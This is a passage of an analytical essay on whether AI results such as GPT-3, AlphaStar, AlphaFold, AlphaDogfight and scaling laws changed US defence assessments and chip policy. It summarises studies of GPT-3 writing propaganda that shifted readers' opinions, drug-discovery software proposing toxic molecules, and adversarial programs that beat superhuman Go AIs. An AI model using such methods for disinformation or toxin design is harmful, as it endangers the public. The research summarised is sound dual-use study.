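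The flight alarmed campaigners against autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, a retired professor of AI and a spokesman for the group Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that the exercise was only a small step from letting software direct lethal force, because the reconnaissance helped to choose targets for missiles. DeepMind said it had not taken part in the project or licensed anything to the air force, and had learned of the project from the press. It had signed a pledge against developing lethal autonomous weapons. Roper thought current AI was too easy to fool for the air force to build fully autonomous aircraft.

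The U-2 flight counts against the view that the results had no military use. Chess does not resemble reconnaissance, so an official who compared the two tasks would have seen no connection. The U-2 team instead compared the structure of the problems. Both have a score, a penalty and a long sequence of choices, and that similarity was enough for the team to apply DeepMind's method to reconnaissance about a year after DeepMind described it.

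The flight still did not change the assessments, and the air force's announcement helps to explain why. Barbara Barrett, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that the flight "directly answers the National Defense Strategy's call to invest in autonomous systems". Barrett treated it as proof that her service was carrying out a strategy published nearly three years earlier, so she had no reason to reconsider that strategy.

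### Machine-written propaganda

The obvious use for GPT-2 and GPT-3 was propaganda, which intelligence services have long produced, and Americans had a recent example. In February 2018 the US Justice Department indicted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that had run fake American social media accounts around the 2016 presidential election. According to the indictment, the company employed hundreds of people and had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016. A program that wrote fluent English could do some of those employees' work.

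The analogy reached Congress within four months of GPT-2's announcement. On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee, chaired by Adam Schiff, held a hearing on deepfakes and other manipulated media. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified while the company was still withholding the two larger versions of GPT-2. The other witnesses were David Doermann, who had run DARPA's programme for detecting doctored images and video; Danielle Citron, a law professor; and Clint Watts, a former FBI agent who studied Russian influence campaigns.

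The discussion was mostly about video. A few weeks earlier, a clip of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed down without AI so that she seemed to slur her words, had spread widely on Facebook. Members of Congress could easily imagine a more convincing fake of a candidate just before an election. A machine that wrote plausible paragraphs was harder to demonstrate visually, and people had already been writing false text for centuries.

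Congress did act on the worry about forged media. The defence act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019, ordered the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign use of deepfakes and authorised up to $5 million in prizes for tools to detect them. The following year's act ordered the Department of Homeland Security to report annually on forged digital content, this time defined to include text as well as sound and pictures. DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme for detecting falsified media, announced in 2019, also covered text.

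Concern about propaganda affected policy more than Gamebreaker had, since it led to orders and laws. But GPT-2 was at most a minor cause of them. Legislators were already worried about deepfake videos before GPT-2 existed, and the laws covered forged content regardless of the tool used to make it. A detection office could do everything Congress asked without assessing how quickly language models were improving.

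In May 2021 researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre, published a direct test of how useful GPT-3 would be to a propagandist. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova had used the model for about six months, and they called their study *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They divided the propagandist's work into six tasks and tried GPT-3 on each:

- writing many short messages on one theme, such as denial of climate change;
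- developing a headline into a full news story;
- rewriting a real article so that it supports a different conclusion;
- inventing new conspiracy theories in the style of QAnon, the American movement that believes in a secret cabal of child abusers;
- writing messages that set racial, religious or political groups against one another;
- changing readers' minds about a question of foreign policy.

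GPT-3 wrote short messages very well with little human help. Its news stories were more consistently convincing after further training on examples of the desired style. It rewrote articles reasonably well in a small test. It easily copied QAnon's cryptic manner, although the researchers could not tell how believers would respond. A person working with the model could produce credible divisive messages within minutes.

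The last task came closest to measuring an effect on the public. The researchers had GPT-3 write short messages about whether to withdraw American troops from Afghanistan and whether to impose sanctions on China, and picked the best ones. They then surveyed Americans on both issues. The share opposed to sanctions was twice as high among people who had read five messages against them as among people who had read none.

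That is a large difference for five short messages, but it is less alarming than it sounds because a person had chosen the messages, the survey measured opinions just after people read them, and few Americans hold firm views on China sanctions that a propagandist would need to overcome. Buchanan and colleagues thought the realistic danger was a person working with GPT-3, and did not claim that the model could run a campaign alone. They also thought that China and Russia could build such a system if they wanted one. They advised defenders to go after the fake accounts that spread propaganda instead of trying to detect whether a machine had written it.

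The study appeared two months after the NSCAI's final report, too late for the commissioners to use. Intelligence analysts had about nine months to consider it before their public assessment of February 2022, which did not mention language models. They may have missed the study, or read it and changed nothing. A monthly budget of $1.25 million is small for a state, so a machine that replaced some of the writers would have saved Russia little money. The professional threat analysts whom Brown and colleagues consulted for the GPT-3 paper had reached a similar view. GPT-3's relevance to propaganda was clear, but in 2021 it seemed to offer hostile governments only a cheaper way of doing what they could already afford.

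### Proteins, toxins and the 2022 experiment

Some of the deadliest poisons are proteins, and viruses use proteins to enter cells, so a reader of the AlphaFold announcement could fear that the same science might help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous pathogen. DeepMind took such questions seriously and consulted more than 30 experts, including specialists in biosecurity, before it released the program and the database.

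AlphaFold 2 did not do what a weapons maker would need. It predicted protein shapes from known sequences but did not propose new sequences, and a protein's shape alone does not reveal how it would affect the human body. Its connection to weapons work lay in what later tools might do, which is much harder for an assessor to write about than a finished system.

The NSCAI's draft report listed DeepMind's first AlphaFold among the benefits of AI to science. In their final report, the commissioners warned that AI might allow someone to engineer a pathogen to be more lethal or to target people with particular genes, but they attributed that danger to the general progress of biotechnology, not to AlphaFold.

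A much less famous system soon provided the concrete example. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to search for new medicines and screen out molecules likely to be toxic. In an experiment, it had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 that it rated as highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents and many compounds new to the researchers. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2022). They made none of the molecules and kept the list private.

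Officials were interested in the subject before the company had a result. Spiez Laboratory, where Invernizzi worked, is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It holds a regular conference on scientific developments that might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. It invited the company to speak about the misuse of drug-discovery software, and the company ran the experiment to prepare for the talk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical treaty, held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, although by then the paper was only one of many reasons for its interest.

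The contrast with AlphaFold supports part of the no-use view. The toxic-molecule experiment was a much smaller scientific achievement, and nobody had checked whether the new compounds were as poisonous as the software predicted or whether anyone could make them. But chemical weapons have a treaty, an inspectorate and government laboratories, and one of those laboratories was already looking for developments of this kind. No comparable institution was looking for results like AlphaFold. Still, a Swiss laboratory's invitation was much less than a change in national strategy, and the Pentagon's strategy of October 2022, published seven months after the paper, did not treat the experiment as a reason to rank AI any higher.

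### A dogfight with a fighter pilot

In August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. The task was itself military, so it needed no analogy to warfare. The name echoes DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Javorsek, the manager of Gamebreaker, ran the trials.

Eight teams, from Lockheed Martin to a company with four employees, had less than a year to build their dogfighting programs, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pandemic moved the final online. On 20 August the program from Heron Systems, one of the Gamebreaker teams that had chosen StarCraft, beat its last rival and then faced a human pilot in a flight simulator. The pilot, call sign Banger, was an instructor-level member of the District of Columbia Air National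 Guard with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Heron's program won all five fights without being hit.

The conditions favoured the program. Both sides had only guns, and the program had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in a real fight (Aviation Today, 2020). Heron's aircraft obeyed the physical limits of an F-16. But the program did not have to follow the safety rules pilots learn in training, such as staying at least 500 feet from the other aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Banger followed those rules at first. He lasted longer with each fight as he learned how the program flew.

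Javorsek wanted to win pilots' respect, and told reporters that he would count the event a success if it convinced only a couple of them. He did not present the result as the end of the fighter pilot. He thought the air force would need about ten years to put even a perfect system into a fighter such as the F-16, and expected it to appear in uncrewed aircraft first.

Three weeks later, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited the trial at a conference on AI as an example of "the tectonic impact of machine learning on the future of warfighting" (*Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*). He promised a contest between real aircraft in 2024 and also praised work on automated chemistry and on sharing radio frequencies. He named none of the six results, although AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were all public by then.

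The speech allows a fair comparison because one official was choosing his examples at one time, and he chose the fighter aircraft. But the dogfight had advantages besides its military subject. DARPA had paid for it, DARPA's staff knew the system, and officers could watch a fellow pilot lose. An official who needed to show that the Pentagon was doing well in AI would naturally prefer a Pentagon project to a laboratory's paper.

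Esper used the dogfight to illustrate a position that the department already held. He based his argument on Russia's and China's ambitions, citing Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. He also said that the private sector led in software and that the Pentagon had to be "fast followers" of it, two years before the defence strategy used almost the same phrase.

### From the simulator to the budget

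DARPA had planned the trials to attract AI developers to an existing programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), so money was available before Heron won. DARPA's *ACE* explains that the programme uses dogfighting to test how far pilots come to trust autonomous systems. One first-phase contract was worth $12.3 million (Shephard Media, *Dynetics secures DARPA Air Combat Evolution Phase 1*), twelve times the figure reported for Gamebreaker.

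After the trials, DARPA moved from simulators to aircraft much as it had planned. Breaking Defense reported that DARPA's 2020 schedule called for live one-on-one fights early in 2023 and larger engagements afterwards. DARPA later asked industry to convert F-16s for these fights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)*. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these tests as the first of their kind in the air.

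Larger sums came later, for a different programme. For a decade until 2024, air force budgets contained only modest investments in AI and autonomy by the standards of major Pentagon programmes, according to *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. That spring the air force requested a much larger budget for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters. Defense Daily's *USAF Boosts NGAD/CCA Request by $980 Million in Fiscal 2025* put the request at $557 million.

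The programme has since grown into one of the largest uses of AI in the American armed forces. In June 2026 the air force ordered its first production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). It requested about $2.37 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the investors' site Primary Ignition (*Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032*, 2026). It now plans to have at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

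This programme is only loosely connected to the dogfight of 2020. Liang (2021) reported in *Shield AI buys Heron Systems* that Shield AI, a defence company in San Diego, bought Heron eleven months after the trials. In 2026 the air force picked Shield AI as one of three companies to begin work on the software that will fly the new jets. But Shield AI already had its own flying software, Hivemind, before it bought Heron, and the air force was already developing semi-autonomous "loyal wingman" drones in its Skyborg programme when Heron won.

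The air force's stated reasons for the new jets also have little to do with the close combat with guns that the trials demonstrated. It wants more aircraft than it could afford if all of them had pilots, and it wants machines to take risks that would otherwise fall on people. AlphaDogfight probably made autonomy more respectable among pilots, whose resistance had slowed the adoption of drones in earlier decades, and this may have made the 2024 decision easier. No public document describes a larger effect.

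AlphaDogfight counts against the second prediction. It had a clear military use, a senior official praised it within weeks, and its sponsors kept their funding. Yet it did not change the judgement of AI in any public threat assessment or defence strategy between 2020 and 2022.

### Where the analogies stopped

Officials and researchers drew a military analogy for every line of work among the six results, often within a year. The claim that the results had no clear military use therefore misdescribes what people thought. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the people who drew these analogies inside the Pentagon ran small projects, such as Gamebreaker, the U-2 laboratory and the navy's BetaStar team of interns, and had no part in writing assessments. Outside the Pentagon, the propaganda analogy reached Congress, but as a question about forged media.

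Through each analogy, the result also reached someone who asked only whether it helped with their existing job. Javorsek wanted to know whether software could break a war game, and later whether pilots would trust it. Legislators wanted to know whether anyone could detect a fake. These were good questions, but they could all be answered without judging AI as a whole.

The most important fact about GPT-3 for a long-range assessment was that a larger model trained in the same way had gained abilities that nobody had trained it for. This fact wasn't specific to any one mission, so an officer responsible for propaganda, air combat or code-breaking could have noticed a small part of it and reasonably judged that part unimportant. An official without a particular mission was best placed to notice the whole, and in 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) came closest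 to having that role. Its commissioners did cite GPT-3, but for its ability to write convincing prose.

A defender of the no-use view could answer that an analogy counts only if it convinces someone with authority over assessments, and that $1 million projects show these analogies convinced people only weakly. This answer has some merit, since the AlphaStar comparison depended on simulations that did not exist and GPT-3 offered propagandists only modest savings. But the dogfight persuaded the Defense Secretary, who used it to support the strategy he already had.

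## The view that leaving assessments alone was sound judgement

Mark Esper's use of the dogfight to support an existing strategy looks complacent only if the strategy needed changing, and some would say it did not. They accept that all six results were real, but argue that none of them let one state do anything new to another within the period an assessment covers. The intelligence chiefs write their threat assessment every year, and a defence strategy guides a few years of budgets. An assessor could have read every paper carefully, seen no new danger within that time, and rightly left the assessment unchanged.

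The three earlier explanations all assume that officials missed something because of where the systems came from, or because they could not try the systems or saw no use for them. If the assessors were right, there is no failure to explain. But this defence holds only if it is correct about the systems themselves, including what they needed to work and how they failed.

### Centuries of practice

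OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing it far more than any person could. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that the program played 180 years of games a day. By April 2019 it had accumulated about 45,000 years, according to OpenAI, an average of 250 years per day of training. The first version of AlphaStar trained for 14 days, and each agent experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

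Both programs practised in the same game in which they later faced people, so the simulation matched the test exactly. Berner and colleagues expected their method to work in other contests between two teams with directly opposed interests, if computers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of the environment at once. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, similarly told PCGamesInsider.biz that if a problem has a simulation that can run at large enough scale, "there's no barrier to what you can do with this". War meets none of these conditions. It involves allies and neutrals, both sides may prefer a ceasefire to a fight to the finish, and no simulator reproduces exhausted crews, broken radios and an enemy's morale well enough to replace real combat.

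The programs also needed a score. A game of Dota has a clear winner, but OpenAI still had to add smaller rewards based on its team's knowledge of the game. When it trained a simpler, one-against-one version with rewards only for winning or losing, the program learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off at a lower standard. A general staff using such a program would have to decide how many aircraft a bridge is worth and whether the answer changes if the bridge is in a city, which are questions that governments and historians dispute.

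AlphaStar also needed a large library of games between people. Vinyals and colleagues tested a version trained without human data, in a simplified setting with one map and one race. It scored 149 on their internal scale, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for StarCraft's own "very easy" computer opponent. No army has a comparable library of modern wars between major powers, with every order on both sides recorded.

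These are good reasons to doubt that a program like AlphaStar could soon plan a campaign, but they are weaker for individual military tasks. Guns-only dogfighting has a score and a decent simulator, and so did the U-2's radar once the air force had turned operating it into a game. A simulator also need not be exact. OpenAI used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. The program trained entirely in simulation and then worked on a physical robot, partly because the researchers had randomly varied the simulated conditions so that it could not depend on any one of them. An assessor could reply that the 2019 threat assessment already forecast more AI for specific applications, and that successes on single tasks confirmed it.

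### Favourable conditions

The limit of 17 heroes was one of several simplifications that helped OpenAI Five. Scripts written by engineers decided which equipment the heroes bought and controlled the courier that delivered it. The match rules also excluded items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, but play with the added heroes only reached about the 95th percentile of players, too low for a match against professionals, and OpenAI had not worked out why.

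OpenAI Five also adapted imperfectly to change, despite its engineers' surgery on the network. A new copy trained from scratch for two months, with the final rules and settings throughout, beat it in more than 98 per cent of games, probably because the original had learned under conditions that no longer applied. Armed forces would face this problem constantly, because the enemy changes its equipment and tactics on purpose.

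AlphaStar's first version had different advantages. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. It played only one of the three races, against the same race, on a single map. It could see every visible unit on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, but its bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's. *Take That Humans*, a newsletter item about the later version, claimed that the first version could perform any number of actions per minute, which does not fit those figures.

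DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or a better view. It trained another version that had to move a camera, and this one was almost as strong on the company's internal leaderboard. MaNa beat a prototype of that version, but it had trained for only seven days. The Grandmaster version of October 2019 no longer had the advantages in clicking and view, though it still could not beat the very best players, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*.

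An assessor who dismissed AlphaStar in January 2019 because of its view of the map would have been right about those matches, but the objection would have been out of date by the autumn. Conditions that make a demonstration easier justify waiting for the next version, but an assessor still needs to follow the work.

### Beating a superhuman player

Game programs had a more lasting weakness, which researchers demonstrated on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to defeat it. This program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could consult KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14 per cent as much compute as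 KataGo's.

Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it defeated KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the stones. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

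A Go expert among the researchers learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he beat a leading KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would hardly ever let a human professional lose to anyone. Wang and colleagues also cite an independent attack on a replica of AlphaZero, one of the six systems. That attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica did not search ahead and 65 per cent when it examined 800 positions a move.

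KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this and two other defences worked. New attackers got past all of them:

- Against a KataGo network from December 2023, which had trained on examples of the trick, an attacker with a new method won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions a move. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.
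- Against a stronger network from May 2024, an attacker using a larger version of the ring won 56 per cent at 65,536 positions a move.
- The researchers put another copy through nine rounds of attack and defence. The last attacker in that series still won 42 per cent at 65,536 positions a move, and a newly trained one won 81 per cent at 512, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute.
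- They replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, a different design, and the ring attack beat that too.

A Go program should be easy to defend, since the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones or pass. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the problem, because training only against equally strong opponents may leave some of a program's blind spots undiscovered.

Smaller studies from 2026 support the same conclusion in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that two card-playing programs, closely matched against each other, differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, based on a single run for each. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that blocked sensibly when a person attacked but still lost "rather consistently" to a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. *When Actions Disappear* (2026)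 took away some of the legal moves of programs playing small poker games, much as jamming and blockade limit what an army can do. Removing well-chosen moves hurt the programs much more than removing moves at random, and the difference grew with the size of the game.

Officials could not have relied on the KataGo attack, which became public in November 2022, a month after the last strategy of the period, but earlier signs of weakness were available. OpenAI had known that its one-against-one program would lose to clever strategies, and 29 public teams had beaten OpenAI Five. Vinyals and colleagues cautioned that their tests did not measure how AlphaStar would fare against opponents who met it repeatedly and searched for its weaknesses, as an enemy would.

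Still, the weakness is a better reason to distrust one's own AI than to stop worrying about a rival's. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, but a country at war would not normally give its enemy that kind of access. A rival could also do a great deal of damage with a fragile system before anyone found a way to beat it.

### GPT-3's errors and the distance from a protein to a weapon

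GPT-3 made mistakes unpredictably rather than in response to a single trick, and its developers documented many of them. Brown and colleagues wrote that its longer passages could become repetitive, lose coherence and contradict themselves. It struggled with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did little better than chance, even with examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues also warned that its confidence did not necessarily match its accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

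The last problem matters most for intelligence work. An analyst can use a source that is wrong a quarter of the time if the errors are easy to spot. GPT-3 wrote its false statements as fluently as its true ones, so somebody had to check everything, which could take as long as writing it. In 2020, GPT-3 was too unreliable to change what an agency could do on the tasks it would most want to hand over, such as summarising intercepted messages or answering factual questions.

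Errors matter less in propaganda, because a person can discard nine bad messages and post the tenth. The defence of the assessors on propaganda therefore rests on the small savings that GPT-3 offered a hostile state, not on the model's mistakes. Their judgement was reasonable for the model of 2020, but it depended on the cost and quality of machine-written text staying roughly the same.

AlphaFold 2 was far more reliable, but it predicted the shapes of proteins and did not design new ones. A person trying to make a virus more dangerous would also want to know what particular mutations do, and AlphaFold's developers had not validated it for that. Even with a perfect design, someone would still have to produce the protein, test it, keep it stable and deliver it to a target. A lack of knowledge about protein shapes had not been holding states back, since the Soviet Union built a huge biological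 weapons programme without any such software, using known diseases that were deadly enough.

The case for leaving the assessment alone is strongest here. A sensible assessor might have noted the direction of the research, but there was no new threat to report.

### The cost of a false alarm

Assessors also have to consider what happens if they warn about something that turns out not to matter. Suppose that p is the probability that a result will affect security within the period of the assessment. If it does, an early warning saves an amount B. If it does not, the warning costs F. A warning is worth giving when

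pB > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (B + F)

If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, assessors should warn once the probability exceeds one in ten. If the two errors are equally bad, they should wait until the danger is more likely than not.

False alarms about AI can be expensive. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, and many Americans feared that Japan was about to take over the computer industry. That fear helped to justify DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began the following year and spent about $1 billion over a decade on goals that included a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. The Japanese project ended without producing the machines that had caused the alarm. The American programme produced some useful research but fell well short of its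 most ambitious aims.

False alarms also damage an intelligence agency's credibility. If an agency had repeated OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, its next warning would have been less credible, because OpenAI had found no misuse by the time it released the full model. Other governments also see public warnings and may respond with military programmes of their own.

However, F depends on the response to the warning. A crash programme costs billions, while assigning two analysts to track language models, or adding a paragraph to an annual report, costs very little. If F is small, the threshold falls almost to zero. Fear of false alarms is therefore a good argument against large new programmes in response to GPT-3, but it does not explain why the threat assessments of 2021 and 2022 left out language models. Space in these assessments is limited, and each new topic leaves less room for missiles and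 terrorism, but both editions already discussed emerging technology.

The NSCAI's draft report provided an argument for patience when it called putting AI to use a slog. The commissioners wrote that AI was "not a strategic surprise", because people could see research progress before its full effects on security arrived. They also repeated the basketball coach John Wooden's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that rushing out systems that failed could damage public confidence in AI. If fielding a known method takes years, officials have time to reassess after a laboratory result and before an enemy can use it.

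But the commissioners themselves saw slow adoption as a reason to begin at once, because delay would leave later Americans to fight a modern opponent with outdated tools. Slow adoption also protects a country only if its rivals adopt no faster, and the commissioners feared that China was better organised to adopt AI quickly.

### Six results judged together

The main objection to this defence is that it examines each result separately. Any one of them could be a curiosity, but they all came within three years, in fields as different as games, language and biology, and surprised experts in each.

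In 2018 OpenAI's researchers wrote that, "contrary to our own expectations", planning over a 45-minute game had not needed fundamentally new methods, only a larger version of an existing one. That August OpenAI Five lost to professional teams, and eight months later it beat the world champions. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute. After AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the AI researcher Jon Dodge told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to become essentially superhuman at StarCraft so quickly, "maybe not for another couple of years". Venki Ramakrishnan said AlphaFold's result came decades earlier than expected.

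If specialists' forecasts were sound, progress should have been slower than predicted about as often as it was faster. Several surprises in the same direction suggest that the forecasts predicted progress too late, and that an assessor who relied on them should have moved the expected dates earlier. This holds even if none of the six systems was dangerous.

Pruet and colleagues draw a similar lesson in stronger terms. They argue that the work that culminated in AlphaGo showed that deep learning will solve any problem for which success can be measured, given enough compute and data, and that the years after 2016 showed that people can put a great many thinking tasks into that form. The first claim would leave war mostly out of reach, because war has no agreed measure of success. The second suggests that more of war will come within reach as researchers learn to turn a commander's or an analyst's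 work into tasks that can be marked right or wrong.

The six results were chosen because they impressed people, and a fair sample would include projects that stalled. They also had different causes. Scale explains much of the success of GPT-3 and OpenAI Five, but AlphaFold 2 used modest compute and succeeded because of a new design and a public archive of protein structures. Nor can a defence planner work out from a general impression of rapid progress which capability to expect, or when. Pruet and colleagues, who work for an AI company and expect great changes, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a way to use the enormous output of AI models that qualitatively changed the foundations of a nation's power. That assessment, made nearly six years after GPT-3, is considerable support for the officials who had kept their annual assessments unchanged.

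This argument is weaker for documents that look further ahead. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold by 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve new missile submarines had gone on its first patrol, the science would be far beyond what planners had allowed for. People who design submarines, or write reports such as *Global Trends 2040*, cannot dismiss a result because it changes nothing this year.

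The NSCAI's forecast that breakthroughs in general AI were "decades away" is open to the same criticism. Regardless of what an analyst in 2020 could have concluded from the trend, the commissioners were forecasting the speed of research, and neither how AlphaStar's camera worked nor the difficulty of fielding software was evidence about that.

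## The view that GPT-3 did change policy, through chips

Joe Biden became president in January 2021, the month the NSCAI's commissioners published their draft forecast. Some of the people he brought to the White House had drawn a different lesson from the same research. They believed that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute, and that the United States and its allies controlled the supply of the necessary chips. On 7 October 2022 the American government restricted China's access to those chips. On this view, GPT-3 did change policy, and its effect appears in the chip restrictions rather than in threat assessments.

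The main source for this view is Ben Buchanan, a co-author of CSET's study of GPT-3 and propaganda, who joined the White House staff in 2021 and later became its special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he called a 2020 paper on scaling laws probably the strongest technical signal of the time. GPT-3 was further evidence that large investments in AI made it more capable. He said this convinced him and others joining the administration that compute mattered, and that they spent 2021 and 2022 putting export controls in place. The controls came out nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT.

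Restricting American companies' sales to one of their largest markets is expensive, so the controls could be better evidence of what officials believed than anything in the assessments.

### The arithmetic of scaling

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) described the regularity that impressed Buchanan. It came out four months before the GPT-3 paper. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

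The loss fell along smooth curves as the models grew. Kaplan and colleagues fitted three formulas, one each for the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI also used for OpenAI Five. The first two formulas apply when only model size or only data limits the model's performance, and the third assumes the developer divides compute optimally between the two.

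Because the exponents are small, large increases in compute reduce the loss only modestly. Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about a fifth (100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79). Halving the loss would take roughly a millionfold increase (2²⁰).

GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. The formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for that much compute and about 2.22 for a hundredth of it. The hundredfold increase therefore raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean, e^−L) from about 11 to about 17 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula to their own test text and GPT-3 learned from a different mixture.

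The appeal of the result was its predictability. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude, and network design mattered surprisingly little. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. If clever designs had mattered most, a government could have done little to slow a rival, because designs spread through published papers. But chips are physical goods made by a few companies, and customs officers can stop them.

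Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the power law weakening at the largest sizes they tried, but wrote that it must flatten eventually. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant for this minimum loss and treats the power law as an empirical fit to a limited range, not a theorem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds nearly the same exponent for compute, about 1/20, but also finds that competing versions of the law diverge above roughly 10²² operations, which is less than the 3 × 10²³ or so used to train GPT-3.

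The formulas also predict only the loss, not whether a model with a lower loss will be able to add numbers, translate or write a news story, which is what a government would want to know. Brown and colleagues showed with GPT-3 that useful abilities grew along with size. Buchanan's argument depends on both papers, because the first established the trend and the second showed why it mattered.

### The correction of 2022

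Kaplan and colleagues also recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model, advice that turned out to be wrong. With ten times the compute, they said, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 and many of its successors followed this pattern, with models getting much larger while each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported on more than 400 models that they had trained at DeepMind to check the advice. They modelled the loss as

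L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where E is the unavoidable error, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. Training compute is roughly 6ND. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of compute gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted α and β came out nearly equal, so the exponent is about one half, and a developer should increase model size and text in equal proportion. For the same reason, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. It is about 20.

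GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. By the corrected rule, OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat both GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model four times Chinchilla's size that had used the same compute as Chinchilla.

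They traced the mistake to two features of the earlier experiments. Kaplan and colleagues had trained every model for the same length of time on the same schedule, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best balance shifts slightly as models grow. Developers have since treated the ratio of 20 more as a reference point than a rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers deliberately training models on far more text than the ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run.

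The correction mattered less for chip policy than for developers. Compute still limited how good a model could be, and the dispute was over how to divide it between model size and training text. However, a developer with a hundred times the compute needed about 3.5 times as much text under the old advice, and needs ten times as much under the new. Buchanan had argued that Washington cared too much about data and too little about compute, but the 2022 results make data somewhat more important than the 2020 scaling laws had implied.

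### From an article to a rule

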